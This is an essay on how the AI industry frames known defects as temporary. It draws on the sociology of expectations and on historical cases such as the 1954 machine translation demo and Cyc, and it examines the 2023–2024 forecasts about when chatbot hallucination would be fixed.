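# How the AI industry presents known defects as problems that progress will solve

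## How sociologists study promises about technology

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have defects that their makers know about. Chatbots present false statements as fact, and driverless cars misjudge streets that most human drivers handle easily. A defect (engineers also say "failure mode") is a recurring failure that is familiar to the people who make or use the system. When a defect comes up in public, the company describes it as temporary, and often so do the researchers and managers who work with its product. They say that the next model, or a few more years of research, will remove it. This is a promise of repair, a statement that further development will make a known defect disappear or stop mattering.

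Some promises to fix defects come true. AI systems now routinely do many things they could not do a few years ago, as some people predicted. Other promises have missed their deadlines or never had one. Investors, customers and legislators have to decide how to respond when a promise is made, and at that point the two kinds sound much alike.

Sociologists have studied promises about technology since the early 1990s. Their work belongs to science and technology studies (STS), which examines how scientific knowledge and technologies develop, including the role of institutions, money and persuasion. One branch of STS, the sociology of expectations, studies how statements about the future, such as forecasts, research roadmaps, chief executives' visions and warnings of disaster, affect the present. *A Sociology of Expectations* (Brown and Michael, 2003) describes this approach as a move from looking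 into the future to looking at it.

### From promise to requirement

Around 1990, scholars of innovation wanted to know why engineers pursue one direction and neglect another when nobody can calculate which will succeed. One answer was that firms use expectations to fill gaps in their knowledge. Harro van Lente, then writing a doctoral thesis at the University of Twente, followed engineers to their conferences and exhibitions and came to think that expectations came first. The firms he watched imagined a world in which some technology existed and everyone took it seriously, then worked out what they should be doing now.

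Van Lente's central claim in *Promising technology* (1993) is that promises turn into requirements. He traced this at several connected levels. The widest was Western culture's faith in technology in general, which he illustrated with the worldwide race for high-definition television. Membrane technology, the fine filtering of liquids and gases, is a smaller case that he studied with his supervisor, Arie Rip, and it shows the sequence more clearly.

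A promise about a technology first draws attention. When someone declares that membranes are a promising field, for example, people start asking who else is in it. Van Lente kept hearing people ask what Shell was planning, what Japan's innovation programmes contained, and how far the Californian companies had got.

A funding body then writes the promise into a programme, and a company writes it into its research plan. "Membrane technology", which had been largely a phrase, now has staff and budgets.

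At this point, what was an option becomes a requirement. A firm that ignores membranes now has to explain why, since its competitors evidently see potential in them, and people in the industry talk about missing the boat or the train. Those who made the promise also face a requirement, because once they have taken money for it they must eventually deliver part of what they promised.

While the technology does not yet perform as promised, others grant it a protected space of money, time and tolerance. *Promising Technosciences in the Economy of Attention* (Audétat, 2022) explains how such a space can last. The promoters must eventually produce a concrete result, but it may fall far short of the original promise as long as it persuades funders to pay for another round.

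Sociologists call a statement performative when it changes the situation it describes, as a forecast does when it attracts the money needed to fulfil it. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026), drawing on *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006), argues that promises about technology work this way because they attract investment, talent and legitimacy, which make the promises more likely to be kept. But an attempt can still fail after a forecast has attracted funding for it. Brown and Michael insist on distinguishing an imagined future from the events that follow, because materials can be hard to work with and the public can be unimpressed.

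Van Lente also noticed that promises nest inside one another. A claim about a new membrane material depends on the promise of membrane technology, which depends in turn on a general conviction that technology progresses. Likewise, a company that expects its next chatbot to make fewer errors may hardly need to defend the claim in detail, because listeners already believe that AI improves. That belief is well founded, but it may not apply to the particular error, and listeners can easily overlook this when the specific promise rests on the general one.

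The cycle of promise and requirement does not always work as van Lente described. Audétat points to promises that brought results but lost their funding because investors found the results dull or an established interest found them inconvenient. He also points to technologies that keep receiving money and credit although the breakthroughs never come, as if their promoters could put off delivering indefinitely. In his account, hardly anyone is held responsible for an undelivered promise unless patients were misled or a court finds fraud, as one did with the managers of the blood-testing company Theranos.

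### Remembered futures

People who hear a promise about a technology usually remember earlier ones. Brown and Michael use the term "retrospecting prospects" for recalling what people once expected of a technology, such as ten years ago. They call it "prospecting retrospects" when people use that memory to answer a present question, such as whether to believe in a technology that has just arrived.

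The distinction came out of interviews about transplanting animal organs into people. The interviewees largely agreed in describing the past as early optimism followed by obstacles. They disagreed about whether newer fields, such as stem cells, would follow the same pattern. Laboratory researchers tended to expect the same obstacles, while some people further from the laboratory thought the newer fields were different in kind and would avoid them.

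Something similar happens in arguments about AI. Defenders of language models, the systems trained to predict text that underlie chatbots, can point to tasks that earlier models failed and later ones mastered, while critics can point to the years when driverless cars were repeatedly said to be about to arrive. Both accounts may be accurate. The two sides disagree about which history the present defect resembles, and more examples of either kind will not settle that until someone specifies what makes the cases alike.

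Brown and Michael note that people also commonly adjust their old expectations to fit how things turned out, and cite research showing that those who retell the making of a successful product forget much of what its success depended on. It is therefore better to judge a promise from the original dated statement than from later recollections, including those of the person who made it.

They also identify a circular argument. Observers take extravagant promises as a sign that a technology is young, then use its youth to explain both the promises and its poor performance, as when someone excuses a faulty product by saying "it's early days". The argument provides no evidence of how developed the technology is.

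### Who doubts, and who is sure

*The Certainty Trough* (MacKenzie, 1998) proposes that uncertainty about a technology varies with people's distance from the work of producing it. Uncertainty is high among those who produce the knowledge, because they have watched tests go wrong and know what judgement went into the figures. It is low among those who use or promote the technology without building it, and it rises again among outsiders and people committed to a rival approach. The certainty trough is the dip in the middle when uncertainty is plotted against distance from the work. Donald MacKenzie, who had earlier written a history of nuclear missile guidance, calls it an oversimplification to suppose that the people closest to a technology trust it most and that only the ignorant fear it.

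If the pattern holds for AI, the most confident promises to fix defects should come from sales departments, managers and ministers, and technical papers should contain more doubt. But a job title is a poor guide to how confident someone will be, because Brown and Michael observed that the same scientist can be a doubting researcher in the laboratory and a confident entrepreneur in front of investors. They explain this by treating the entrepreneur as a user of the researcher's knowledge. In AI, where founders are often researchers, a person may switch between the two roles within a single interview.

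Lahsen spent time among climate modellers and the atmospheric scientists around them, and found that the modellers were sometimes less able than users to identify the shortcomings of their own models. She also had difficulty distinguishing producers from users, because many people at many sites contributed to the models. The same is true of large AI systems. The certainty trough is therefore a reason to check what builders say in their technical documents and to notice when it differs from the announcement, but it does not show that the builders' doubts are correct.

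In Brown and Michael's interviews, the trough had narrowed as the difficulties became known, until few people were left in it. By then a good deal of money had usually changed hands. Little restrains the person making the promise. Brown and Michael point out that entrepreneurs can gain at once from a rising share price, while investors, patients and public bodies tend to bear the burden of a failure years later.

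### Hype and the hype cycle

Hype is a collective surge of strong claims and attention around a technology, whether or not the claims prove true. Scholars disagree about whether true claims can count as hype. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (2024), which examines AI researchers' own part in hype, applies the term to any claim about performance or capability that lacks empirical or rigorous theoretical support. Michalec (2025), in *Will the bubble burst?*, includes exaggeration in her definition but gives equal weight to promotion, leadership, strong emotion and collective frenzy. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) describes hype as a short-lived phenomenon that sometimes leads to breakthroughs but often does not. The wider definition is better suited to studying promises to fix defects. Under the narrow one, an observer would have to decide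 whether a claim has support before describing the surge around it, and a well-supported claim can attract a frenzy as easily as an unsupported one.

The best-known model of hype is the "hype cycle", a five-phase curve drawn in 1995 by Jackie Fenn, an analyst at Gartner, which sells technology research to businesses. A technology trigger, often a demonstration with no usable product behind it, sets off publicity. Attention climbs to a peak of inflated expectations. Experiments then disappoint, and interest falls into a trough of disillusionment (unrelated to MacKenzie's trough). Second and third generations of the product appear on the slope of enlightenment, and mainstream adoption takes off at the plateau of productivity.

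Gartner has published such curves every year since, but few technologies seem to follow them. The Economist traced a range of breakthrough technologies in 2024 and estimated that perhaps a fifth went from innovation through excitement and despondency to wide adoption. Many spread without these swings. It also estimated that six in ten of those that fell into the trough never rose again. In 2016 Michael Mullany reviewed two decades of Gartner's charts and found that most of the important technologies adopted since 2000 had not appeared on them early. Critics add that the curve doesn't plot a measured quantity, so nobody can establish where a technology stands on it. In 2026 Akiyama, Long and Yoshida argued that social dynamics alone can produce the curve's shape, whatever the maturity of the technology. Audétat objects that Gartner takes part in the market for promises that it claims to chart.

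The hype cycle curve shows recovery as the normal sequel to disappointment, which is reassuring to anyone selling a product with a known defect. The Economist estimates that the odds of recovery are somewhat worse than even. AI research did recover from its "winters", the periods when funding fell away, but that is little evidence that any single product will recover.

### The promise of repair as an argument

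People who promise that a technology's defects will be fixed seldom spell out their argument. A spokesman says that the technology is young and improving quickly, and leaves the listener to infer the rest. The full argument is as follows.

1. The system has a defect, and its makers know it.
2. Defects of this kind shrink as development goes on.
3. This defect will shrink before the harm it does matters.
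4. So funding, use and light regulation may continue.

Barkett examined two essays from late 2024, one by Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, and one by Dario Amodei, who heads its competitor Anthropic. One device they share is what Barkett calls "qualified acknowledgment", in which the writer makes real concessions about risk that the surrounding optimism absorbs. Admitting a defect can work in the same way, because it makes the speaker sound candid and so makes the forecast that progress will fix the defect more believable. However, Barkett relied on a close reading of two texts, and he says this method cannot show whether readers are persuaded.

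The claim that such defects shrink is a generalisation from experience, and whether it holds depends on which defects it covers. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (Sharma, 2024) examines what Sharma calls Impossible AI, systems for tasks that no system could perform, such as reading a person's criminality or emotions from the face. Their errors look like ordinary errors. Some researchers, finding that emotion recognition works worse for certain age groups, have called for more inclusive development so that the technology can reach its potential. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology defended part of the field as emerging, experimental work and attributed its mistakes to spurious correlations. But if critics are right that faces do not reveal emotion in any uniform way, better data will not help, because the task itself cannot be done. Sharma identifies the underlying mistake as what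 Raji and colleagues call the "fallacy of AI functionality", the assumption that a system basically works and only needs fixing. He accepts the examples of impossibility provisionally, and they are open to dispute, but they show that a defect can resist development for a reason that its error rate does not reveal.

Four checks test the argument, each at a different joint.

A claim about when a defect will be fixed can be tested if it gives a date and a measurable target. Without a date, nobody can call the promise late, which allows the endless postponement that Audétat describes. If there is no measure, the speaker can redefine the defect when the date arrives. "Our system will improve" gives neither. A testable version would be "By next June, the error rate on this public test will fall from five per cent to below one per cent", which also makes the opening admission specific by stating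 how bad the defect is now.

Researchers can test whether this defect is one that shrinks with progress if someone names a mechanism for reducing it, such as a new training method, an additional sensor, or a program that looks up answers before giving them. Someone must be able to explain why the mechanism acts on the cause of the error, and others must be able to check whether it does. An appeal to progress in general is another example of van Lente's nested promise.

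We can test the generalisation by checking whether similar promises were kept. It is hard to choose which promises to compare, a difficulty that also appears in Brown and Michael's interviews. A firm's record on speed or price is weak evidence of its record on false answers, and the promises people remember are not a fair sample of those made.

The remaining check is to identify who is harmed while the defect remains. It tests the phrase "before the harm matters", which always contains an unstated judgement about whom it matters to. A shareholder who can sell and a patient who has acted on wrong advice will judge the same delay differently. The check also affects the conclusion, because even a sound forecast does not by itself justify continued use if the people harmed in the meantime had no say in the delay.

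A promise can come true without passing all four checks. Engineers have removed many defects without announcing a date, and larger models have gained abilities whose mechanism nobody could explain beforehand. A promise that passes all four can also fail. The checks measure how much reason a listener had to believe the promise when it was made, so a case history also needs to record whether it came true.

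### Two objections

Sociologists of expectations deliberately study promises without asking whether they are true, which can look to an engineer or an investor like leaving out the only part that matters. Brown and Michael describe with approval a volume whose contributors made no predictions about the fate of the innovations they wrote about. Barkett sets aside the accuracy of Altman's and Amodei's projections to ask which institutions could contest them.

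Sociologists have good reason not to judge whether a promise is true while its outcome is open. Nobody can yet know whether the forecast is true, but its effects on budgets and laws can be observed. And when a promise is performative, its truth depends partly on how people respond, so an observer who judges it early becomes part of that response. These reasons weaken once the promised date has passed. Michalec, who works in the field, concedes that some occasions call for precision, such as regulating safety-critical equipment or holding public investment to account, and she asks who has the authority to separate true from false. A dated, measurable target partly answers her question, because the person who made the promise has set the test and the observer only has to check the result.

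The other objection comes from Lee Vinsel, a professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech. He accuses critics of technology of "criti-hype", which means repeating the inflated claims of the people they attack, but with the benefits recast as dangers, and so helping to advertise the product. In Vice's podcast *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, on which Vinsel was a guest, the presenters apply the word to talk of AI catastrophe. Sharma sees the same danger in campaigns for regulation, where advocates who discuss emotion recognition only as a matter of bias and fairness risk conceding that it works. NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is*, a summary of an essay that Vinsel published in 2024, reports a related complaint that academics who deplore the harms of technology choose to study emerging devices that hardly anyone uses and that currently harm nobody.

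Sociologists who study promises about technology can also make those promises more credible. One of van Lente's interviewees told him that membrane technology must be worth taking into account because someone from a university was now describing its history. Audétat finds that popularity makes a promise more compelling to those with a stake in it, whether the popularity expresses enthusiasm or concern.

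Vinsel's objection applies most to critics who accept a claimed capability and argue only about its consequences. It applies less to critics who start with a defect, because they are writing about something the system does badly now, to people who are using it now. That is roughly the subject Vinsel recommends. The objection also needs qualifying, because a warning about a future capability is inflated if the capability does not arrive, but early if it does. The only way to tell which is to keep the dated claim and compare it with what happened.

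## Early AI research: missed deadlines, renewed promises and limits that fell

Researchers promised to remove their machines' defects decades before today's AI companies existed. Two of these early promises, a 1954 forecast about automatic translation and a 1985 plan to give computers common sense, can still be checked because they were published with target dates.

### Machine translation, 1954 to 1966

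On 7 January 1954 IBM and Georgetown University showed journalists and officials in New York a computer that turned Russian into English. An operator who knew no Russian punched sentences onto cards, and the machine printed each translation within seconds. The system had 250 Russian words and six rules, according to IBM's press release, *701 Translator* (1954).

The rules used number tags in the machine's dictionary. The Russian for "major general" is *gyeneral mayor*, with the words the other way round. The entry for *mayor* had the tag 110, which made the machine look back for a tag 21. The entry for *gyeneral* had that tag, so the machine printed the two words in reverse order. Under other rules, the machine chose between two meanings of a word by checking its neighbour, or inserted and dropped words to fit English.

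Leon Dostert, the Georgetown linguist behind the project, acknowledged that nobody could yet put a Russian book in at one end and take an English one out at the other. He called the demonstration a "Kitty Hawk", after the site of the Wright brothers' first flights. But he predicted that electronic translation in important fields might well be an accomplished fact in "five, perhaps three years", and told reporters that a hundred rules would be enough for 20,000 words. Plumb (1954), in *Russian is turned into English by a fast electronic translator*, reported on the front page of the New York Times that IBM expected to have a purpose-built translating machine in three to five years.

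The historian John Hutchins shows in *The first public demonstration of machine translation* how little the event supported these figures. The linguists had picked sentences to suit the rules, and the sentences outside chemistry, which the newspapers liked best, could only have been stored whole in the computer's memory. Dostert also wanted the demonstration to attract research money, and it did. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) provided some $400,000 over three years, and later nearly $1.5 million. The successor team of more than twenty people studied the 1954 coding for a few months and then abandoned the method that had raised the money. Other groups in America, Europe and the Soviet Union took up machine translation, much as the firms van Lente describes entered a field once a rival had declared it promising.

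In 1962, three years after the later of Dostert's dates, the Georgetown project tried to produce useful translations and found that people had to correct them. The corrected translations took slightly longer to produce and cost more than ordinary translation, according to ALPAC (1966), the report of a committee that the project's government funders set up in 1964. ALPAC also cites a test in which people read Russian physics papers in unedited machine translation. They were 10 per cent less accurate and 21 per cent slower than with human translations, and their comprehension was 29 per cent lower. One program could not determine which of two meanings a Russian word had, so it printed "onion/bow" in a list of plants sent into space.

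ALPAC concluded that no machine had translated general scientific text and that none was about to. It printed some of the 1954 sentences beside the newer output, noted that the older ones read better, and called such early results "deceptively encouraging". Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, objects that this compared a showpiece built for a few sentences with general systems, some experimental, working on unprepared text. The objection is fair to the later systems, but it makes the 1954 forecast look worse, because the funders had based their expectations on the showpiece.

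ALPAC put the cost of machine translation research at some $20 million over ten years, but Hutchins found that this sum included computer equipment and unrelated linguistics. He estimated that $12–13 million had gone to American research on machine translation. After the ALPAC report, large-scale public funding in the United States stopped for about twenty years, although Georgetown's had already ended in 1963. Nelson (1967), writing in Science, found only a few American institutions still working on machine translation.

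The ALPAC report called a quick success in machine translation very unlikely, but the public took it to mean that machine translation was hopeless. The report includes a letter from Victor Yngve, who ran the project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Yngve agreed that machine translation was useless without human editing, but he was convinced that fully automatic translation would come "some day" and said it was anybody's guess when. Nobody could have tested his promise in 1966, but it later came true.

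### Cyc and the brittleness of expert systems

In the 1980s companies invested in expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists to a task such as diagnosis. These systems often performed impressively within their speciality but were "brittle" outside it. They failed on cases their builders had not foreseen, usually without any sign that their rules did not cover the case.

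Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) argued in *CYC* that when a person's specialist knowledge runs out, the person falls back on general knowledge or on an analogy with some distant subject, while an expert system has nothing to fall back on. Their project, Cyc, which Douglas Lenat had started in 1984 at a research company in Austin, Texas, was meant to supply the missing knowledge by hand. The article gives an example of how much knowledge is needed. Anyone who reads "Napoleon died on St. Helena. Wellington was saddened" gathers that Wellington outlived Napoleon and heard the news. A program can work this out only if someone has told it that people react to events they know about, that the dead do not hear news, and that news about famous people travels.

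The plan depended on entries becoming easier to write. Staff could copy and edit existing entries, and as the collection grew, Cyc would find suitable ones to copy by analogy and do part of the editing itself. In 1985 each encyclopedia article required dozens of new common-sense entries. Lenat and colleagues guessed that this would eventually fall to about one new entry for every ten articles. They estimated that encoding a one-volume encyclopedia of 30,000 articles would take about 150 person-years, and planned for the project to take roughly a decade.

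Few promises of repair include so many numbers, and this one also had a named mechanism. The article also sets out what to do if each milestone is missed. One failure would be a reason to rethink the whole project, but for most of the others the remedy is better tools, more staff or another approach to the same goal. The most important test of brittleness was whether expert systems improved when connected to Cyc. If they did not, according to the article, Cyc might not yet have passed the "knee of the curve", and the researchers might have to wait until it neared its final size. On that reading, a disappointing result before then meant only that the project was unfinished.

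When the decade was up, Lenat's *CYC* (1995) reported a person-century of effort and about a million hand-made axioms, and surveyed applications that the technology had made possible or soon would. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes another start, with a new company, Lucid, selling Cyc's knowledge to hospitals and banks, and a personal assistant in development. Liu's obituary-style essay *Cyc* puts the total at 40 years, 2,000 person-years, $200 million and 30 million rules, and finds no evidence of general intelligence. The essay also says that Lenat repeatedly predicted an imminent breakthrough, in a passage reproduced in *Obituary for Cyc* (2025).

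Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life* gives a more positive account of Cyc. Ramanathan Guha, who worked on Cyc in its early years and later at Google, credits it with ideas about reasoning at scale and representing context that have touched most people's lives. The CIA and Goldman Sachs were among its paying clients, which may help explain how it lasted so long. But the promise was to cure brittleness, and Liu complains that the company's secrecy made it hard for outsiders to judge even how much progress it had made.

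### The first-step fallacy

Hubert Dreyfus, a Berkeley philosopher who had criticised AI since the 1960s, thought such forecasts shared a mistake, which he called the "first-step fallacy". Forecasters assumed that an early success was the start of continuous progress towards the goal. In a 2012 article, Dreyfus compared this to climbing a hill and expecting to reach the sky by carrying on. He took the phrase "first-step fallacy" from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, the logician whom MIT had hired in 1951 to survey the prospects of machine translation.

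Dostert's arithmetic is a clear example, because going from six rules to a hundred meant assuming that ordinary Russian differed from his sixty sentences only in quantity. Dreyfus's wider view was that everyday understanding rests on skill and bodily experience, and that no number of facts and rules can produce it. Cyc came close to testing this view, since Lenat built a large collection of facts and rules and it did not produce understanding. That result favours Dreyfus, though one failed project cannot show that every similar project would fail.

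Neural networks, programs that adjust themselves by learning from examples, did eventually overcome an early limit. Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, a very simple neural network from the late 1950s, prompted extravagant forecasts in the press. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that networks with a single layer cannot learn certain distinctions, and they suspected that adding layers would not help much. Researchers returned to networks with several layers in the 1980s, and such networks have dominated AI since about 2012. The perceptron was a first step toward the results people had expected, but those results took some fifty years to arrive.

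The fallacy is real, but identifying it proves less than Dreyfus supposed. An early success is poor evidence that the rest will follow, but the rest may still follow. Dreyfus went further in the 2012 article, where he saw no reason to think that researchers were making progress towards AI at all, though he had always criticised mainly hand-written rules and was easier on neural networks. A more useful test is whether a system keeps improving on material that its builders did not choose. The 1954 method was never tested this way, and the translation systems that followed did badly on such material.

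### Winters, and what survived them

Histories of AI usually divide these episodes into summers of enthusiasm and "winters" of lost funding, one in the mid-1970s and another around 1990. Ballatore and Natale (2023), in *Technological failures, controversies and the myth of AI*, think this division is misleading. In the 1960s, supposedly a time of optimism, popular science magazines were already printing sceptics alongside enthusiasts. Ballatore and Natale describe the thinking machine as a technological myth, meaning a set of beliefs that has spread through a culture, whether or not they are true. One of those beliefs is that the machine is feasible in the near future. They argue that the dispute between sceptics and enthusiasts kept the question open and in public view, so failure and controversy helped the myth to last. They compare AI to parapsychology, which one sociologist thinks could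 not exist without its quarrel with sceptics, though they grant that AI has much better results.

Machine translation fits this thesis badly. Failure did not sustain the field in the United States. Hutchins recalls that an interest in the subject became almost shameful there. This may be because ALPAC could measure how long a translation took and what it cost, whereas no trial is likely to settle whether a machine can think. The thesis is better at explaining why that question survives than what happens to a particular promise. It is also hard to see what would count against the thesis, since Ballatore and Natale hold that successes feed the myth too.

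In *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence*, Galanos (2023) studied how researchers lived through these periods, using documents going back to 1955 and interviews with 25 specialists in Britain. In the usual British account, a 1973 report by the mathematician James Lighthill froze the field. A retired researcher who was in Edinburgh at the time told Galanos that the report's effect had been "somewhat exaggerated", and that rival AI groups there had supplied some of the criticism. In the 1980s, alarmed by a Japanese computing programme, the government began spending again, but it avoided the name AI and funded "intelligent knowledge-based systems". Researchers hated the phrase but "still took the money", one of them recalled.

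The winters also did not affect everyone equally. A man who studied AI in the early 1990s had noticed no winter, while another remembered how hard it was to sell investors an AI-run fund in 2007 and 2008, outside any official winter. Galanos concludes that hype moves from one social group to another and that the work continues under other names. By the late 2010s, "AI" had become the preferred label, and a construction engineer complained that reviewers would reject a proposal for "traditional machine learning" because it was not AI.

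Many interviewees said that hype could damage their research, and many also admitted that they often had to exaggerate slightly to win funds. The sample is small and British, and some of the memories were decades old, but people have little reason to invent such an admission. It also fits Brown and Michael's description of a researcher who has doubts but becomes confident in front of investors.

Other pressures come from the way researchers test their systems. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* points to systems that do well in the laboratory but are put to use without proper trials in real conditions, and to benchmarks (standard tests) that do not measure the ability they are supposed to. Funders who want quick returns add to this by rewarding researchers who emphasize novelty over reliability. This sometimes leads to cheating, as when the Chinese company Baidu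 broke the rules of a well-known image-recognition test in 2015. In an earlier case, at a conference in England in 1961, a machine-translation group that had split off from Georgetown showed excellent translations from *Pravda* but refused to let anyone try another Russian text.

### Limits that fell

Machine translation did become usable. Prószéky's *Almost fifty years after the (first?) ALPAC report* dates the change to the 1990s. Adding more grammar and meaning to the programs had produced disappointing results, but large collections of text were now available, and programs could use existing translations to estimate which rendering was most likely. Google opened a free service of this kind in 2006 and began moving it to neural networks in 2016. The machine translation Dostert had forecast for 1959 at the latest arrived some four or five decades late, by a method he had not proposed. Yngve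 had thought that a machine would first have to "understand" the text, and people who use today's systems still disagree about whether they do.

The old kind of brittleness has also largely gone, again through a different method from the one promised. A language model can respond sensibly on thousands of subjects without hand-written rules for them because it has learned from an enormous quantity of text. Lenat and colleagues considered machine learning in 1985 and concluded that it would not scale up without a large store of knowledge to start from. They correctly saw that machines lacked broad knowledge but were wrong about how a machine would have to get it. The newer systems have a different characteristic failure, the confident false statement, which has a separate history.

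More recent limits have fallen much faster. In 2024 *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* cited tests of planning and abstraction on which language models did far worse than people, and suggested that the models were "perhaps of limited practical utility". In October 2025 Mazeika and colleagues introduced the *Remote Labor Index*, which gives AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid for and measures how often the result is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 per cent. In November 2026 Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 per cent for two other leading models. The projects come from ordinary commerce, so a system that worked only in demonstrations would fail them. The best model still falls short of the professional on almost six projects in ten.

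On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch (2026) reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* that the company withdrew three of the manuscripts over a sign error. According to Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so it solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, followed in November. In December, another OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology, as GeekRadar (2026) reported in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*.

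The companies had said that language models would do more with more computing power and further training, and this time the promise held, although the training came to include much practice on tasks with checkable answers as well as predicting text. Sceptics are now proved wrong sooner. ALPAC's judgement that there was no prospect of useful machine translation held for about a quarter of a century, while the doubts of 2024 about practical usefulness were out of date within two years.

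## Hallucination in language models

A chatbot can cite a book that nobody wrote, or get someone's birthday wrong, in the same fluent prose it uses for facts. People usually call such a statement a hallucination. In 2023 and 2024, several people in the AI industry predicted how long the problem would last. The dates they gave have passed, and researchers have measured hallucination often enough to check the predictions.

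### Why text prediction produces falsehoods

Developers build a chatbot in two stages. In pretraining, a program adjusts itself until it predicts a huge collection of text well. The result is called a "base model". In post-training, developers turn the base model into a usable assistant by rewarding the kinds of answers they prefer.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains how each stage contributes to the problem. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Pretraining text has no labels marking statements as true or false, so a model learns only what statements look like. That is enough for spelling and punctuation, which follow the same rules in millions of documents. Birthdays follow no rule, so if someone's birthday appears only once in the text, perhaps in an obituary, no other sentence helps the model get it right, although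 it has learned from thousands of sentences how people state birthdays. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

The paper's mathematics compares writing statements with sorting them. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them true ones from the training text and half random errors. Any language model can sort the pile, if we count a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. Kalai and colleagues prove that, for a base model,

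error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − (valid answers ÷ possible errors) − δ

For birthdays the ratio in brackets is tiny, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, is small when the model is well calibrated, which roughly means that its probabilities match how often things are true. Standard pretraining pushes models towards calibration. A base model that cannot tell true birthdays from false ones will therefore write some false ones, even if every sentence in its training text was true.

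The theory also gives an approximate minimum error rate for facts of this kind. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the base model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to a statistical method of Alan Turing's, which uses the share of things seen only once to estimate how many remain unseen.

Better engineering can remove some other false answers. In ten separate trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered that "DEEPSEEK" has two or three Ds. Language models receive text in chunks, not letter by letter, which makes letters harder to count. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers, spelled out the word and correctly counted one D.

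### The forecasts of 2023 and 2024

In June 2023, Sam Altman visited the Indraprastha Institute of Information Technology in Delhi on a world tour. Ganesh Bagler, a professor there, had spent years trying to get AI systems to invent South Asian recipes. He told Altman that hallucinations might still be acceptable in ChatGPT, but that a hallucinated recipe was a serious problem, and asked for his view.

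*Tech experts are starting to doubt that ChatGPT and A.I. 'hallucinations'* (O'Brien, 2023) reports that Altman thought OpenAI would get the problem to "a much, much better place" in "a year and a half, two years". By then, he said, "we won't still talk about these". He added that there was a balance between creativity and perfect accuracy, and that the model would need to learn which one the user wanted. The audience laughed when he said he probably trusted ChatGPT's answers "the least of anybody on Earth". The joke is an example of what Barkett calls qualified acknowledgment, because Altman admits the defect without weakening his forecast.

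Others in the industry were more cautious about dates. Daniela Amodei, president of Anthropic, told O'Brien that every current model hallucinated to some extent. Because models predict the next word, she said, "there will be some rate at which the model does that inaccurately". Bill Gates wrote that he was optimistic models could learn "over time" to distinguish fact from fiction, and pointed to a 2022 OpenAI paper as promising work.

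Shane Orlick, president of Jasper, which sells AI writing tools to marketing firms, called hallucinations "an added bonus" because they gave his customers ideas. He expected companies such as Google to work on the problem and the models to keep improving, though perhaps never to become perfect. Hallucinations can help copywriters, who can discard bad slogans, but not a cook following a recipe with a made-up ingredient.

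Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, disagreed with all of them. "This isn't fixable," she said, because the technology did not suit the uses companies proposed. A language model selects one plausible word after another, and in her view it produces correct and false statements in the same way. She accepted that developers could tune models to be right more often, but expected the remaining errors to concern obscure matters, where readers would be less likely to notice them.

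The same summer, Mustafa Suleyman, then chief executive of Inflection AI, predicted on X that hallucinations would be "largely eliminated by 2025". Crovitz recounts the argument that followed in *AI gets accurate*. Gary Marcus, a scientist who often criticises the industry, offered to bet $25,000 against the forecast and at first got no reply. Sridhar Ramaswamy, a former Google executive, asked Suleyman for relevant papers, in effect asking how hallucinations would be eliminated. Marcus later reported that Suleyman had defined "largely eliminated" as still being wrong up to 20 per cent of the time. If Marcus, who was Suleyman's opponent in the argument, is right, the forecast was far more modest than it sounded.

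Gordon Crovitz, co-chief executive of NewsGuard, predicted that 2024 would be the year when models "begin to stop" making things up. He argued that the companies had every incentive to fix the problem, because businesses and governments would pay for trustworthy information. He also had a financial interest in such efforts, since NewsGuard licenses its ratings of news sources to Microsoft for this purpose.

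Raza Habib, founder of the London company Humanloop, gave the shortest deadline. At a conference in April 2024, Fortune reported, he said that hallucination could be solved "within a year". He also gave the most specific reason. Before post-training, he said, a model's confidence in an answer corresponds well to whether the answer is true, and training on human preferences then undoes this. On this account, developers had to preserve something the model already had, which should be easier than creating it. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI charts for GPT-4 that support his claim about calibration. Habib also doubted that the problem needed solving, because people were used to checking search results and some invention was useful in creative work.

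### How tests reward guessing

If base models are reasonably well calibrated, post-training should be able to teach them to say "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that it often teaches them to guess instead, because of how the field scores its tests.

Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 20 per cent chance of answering a question correctly, a guess gains 0.2 points on average, while declining to answer gains nothing. A developer who wants a high score therefore has a reason to train the model to guess, however poor its chances. If tests deducted one point for a wrong answer, the same guess would lose 0.6 points on average (0.2 − 0.8), and declining would be the better choice.

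Tests can set the penalty for wrong answers to suit the risk. If a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, guessing improves the expected score only when the chance of being right is above the threshold *t*. The penalty is one point for a threshold of 50 per cent, three for 75 per cent and nine for 90 per cent. (The paper prints two for 75 per cent, but its formula gives three.) Kalai and colleagues want the main tests to state such a threshold in the instructions for each question. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

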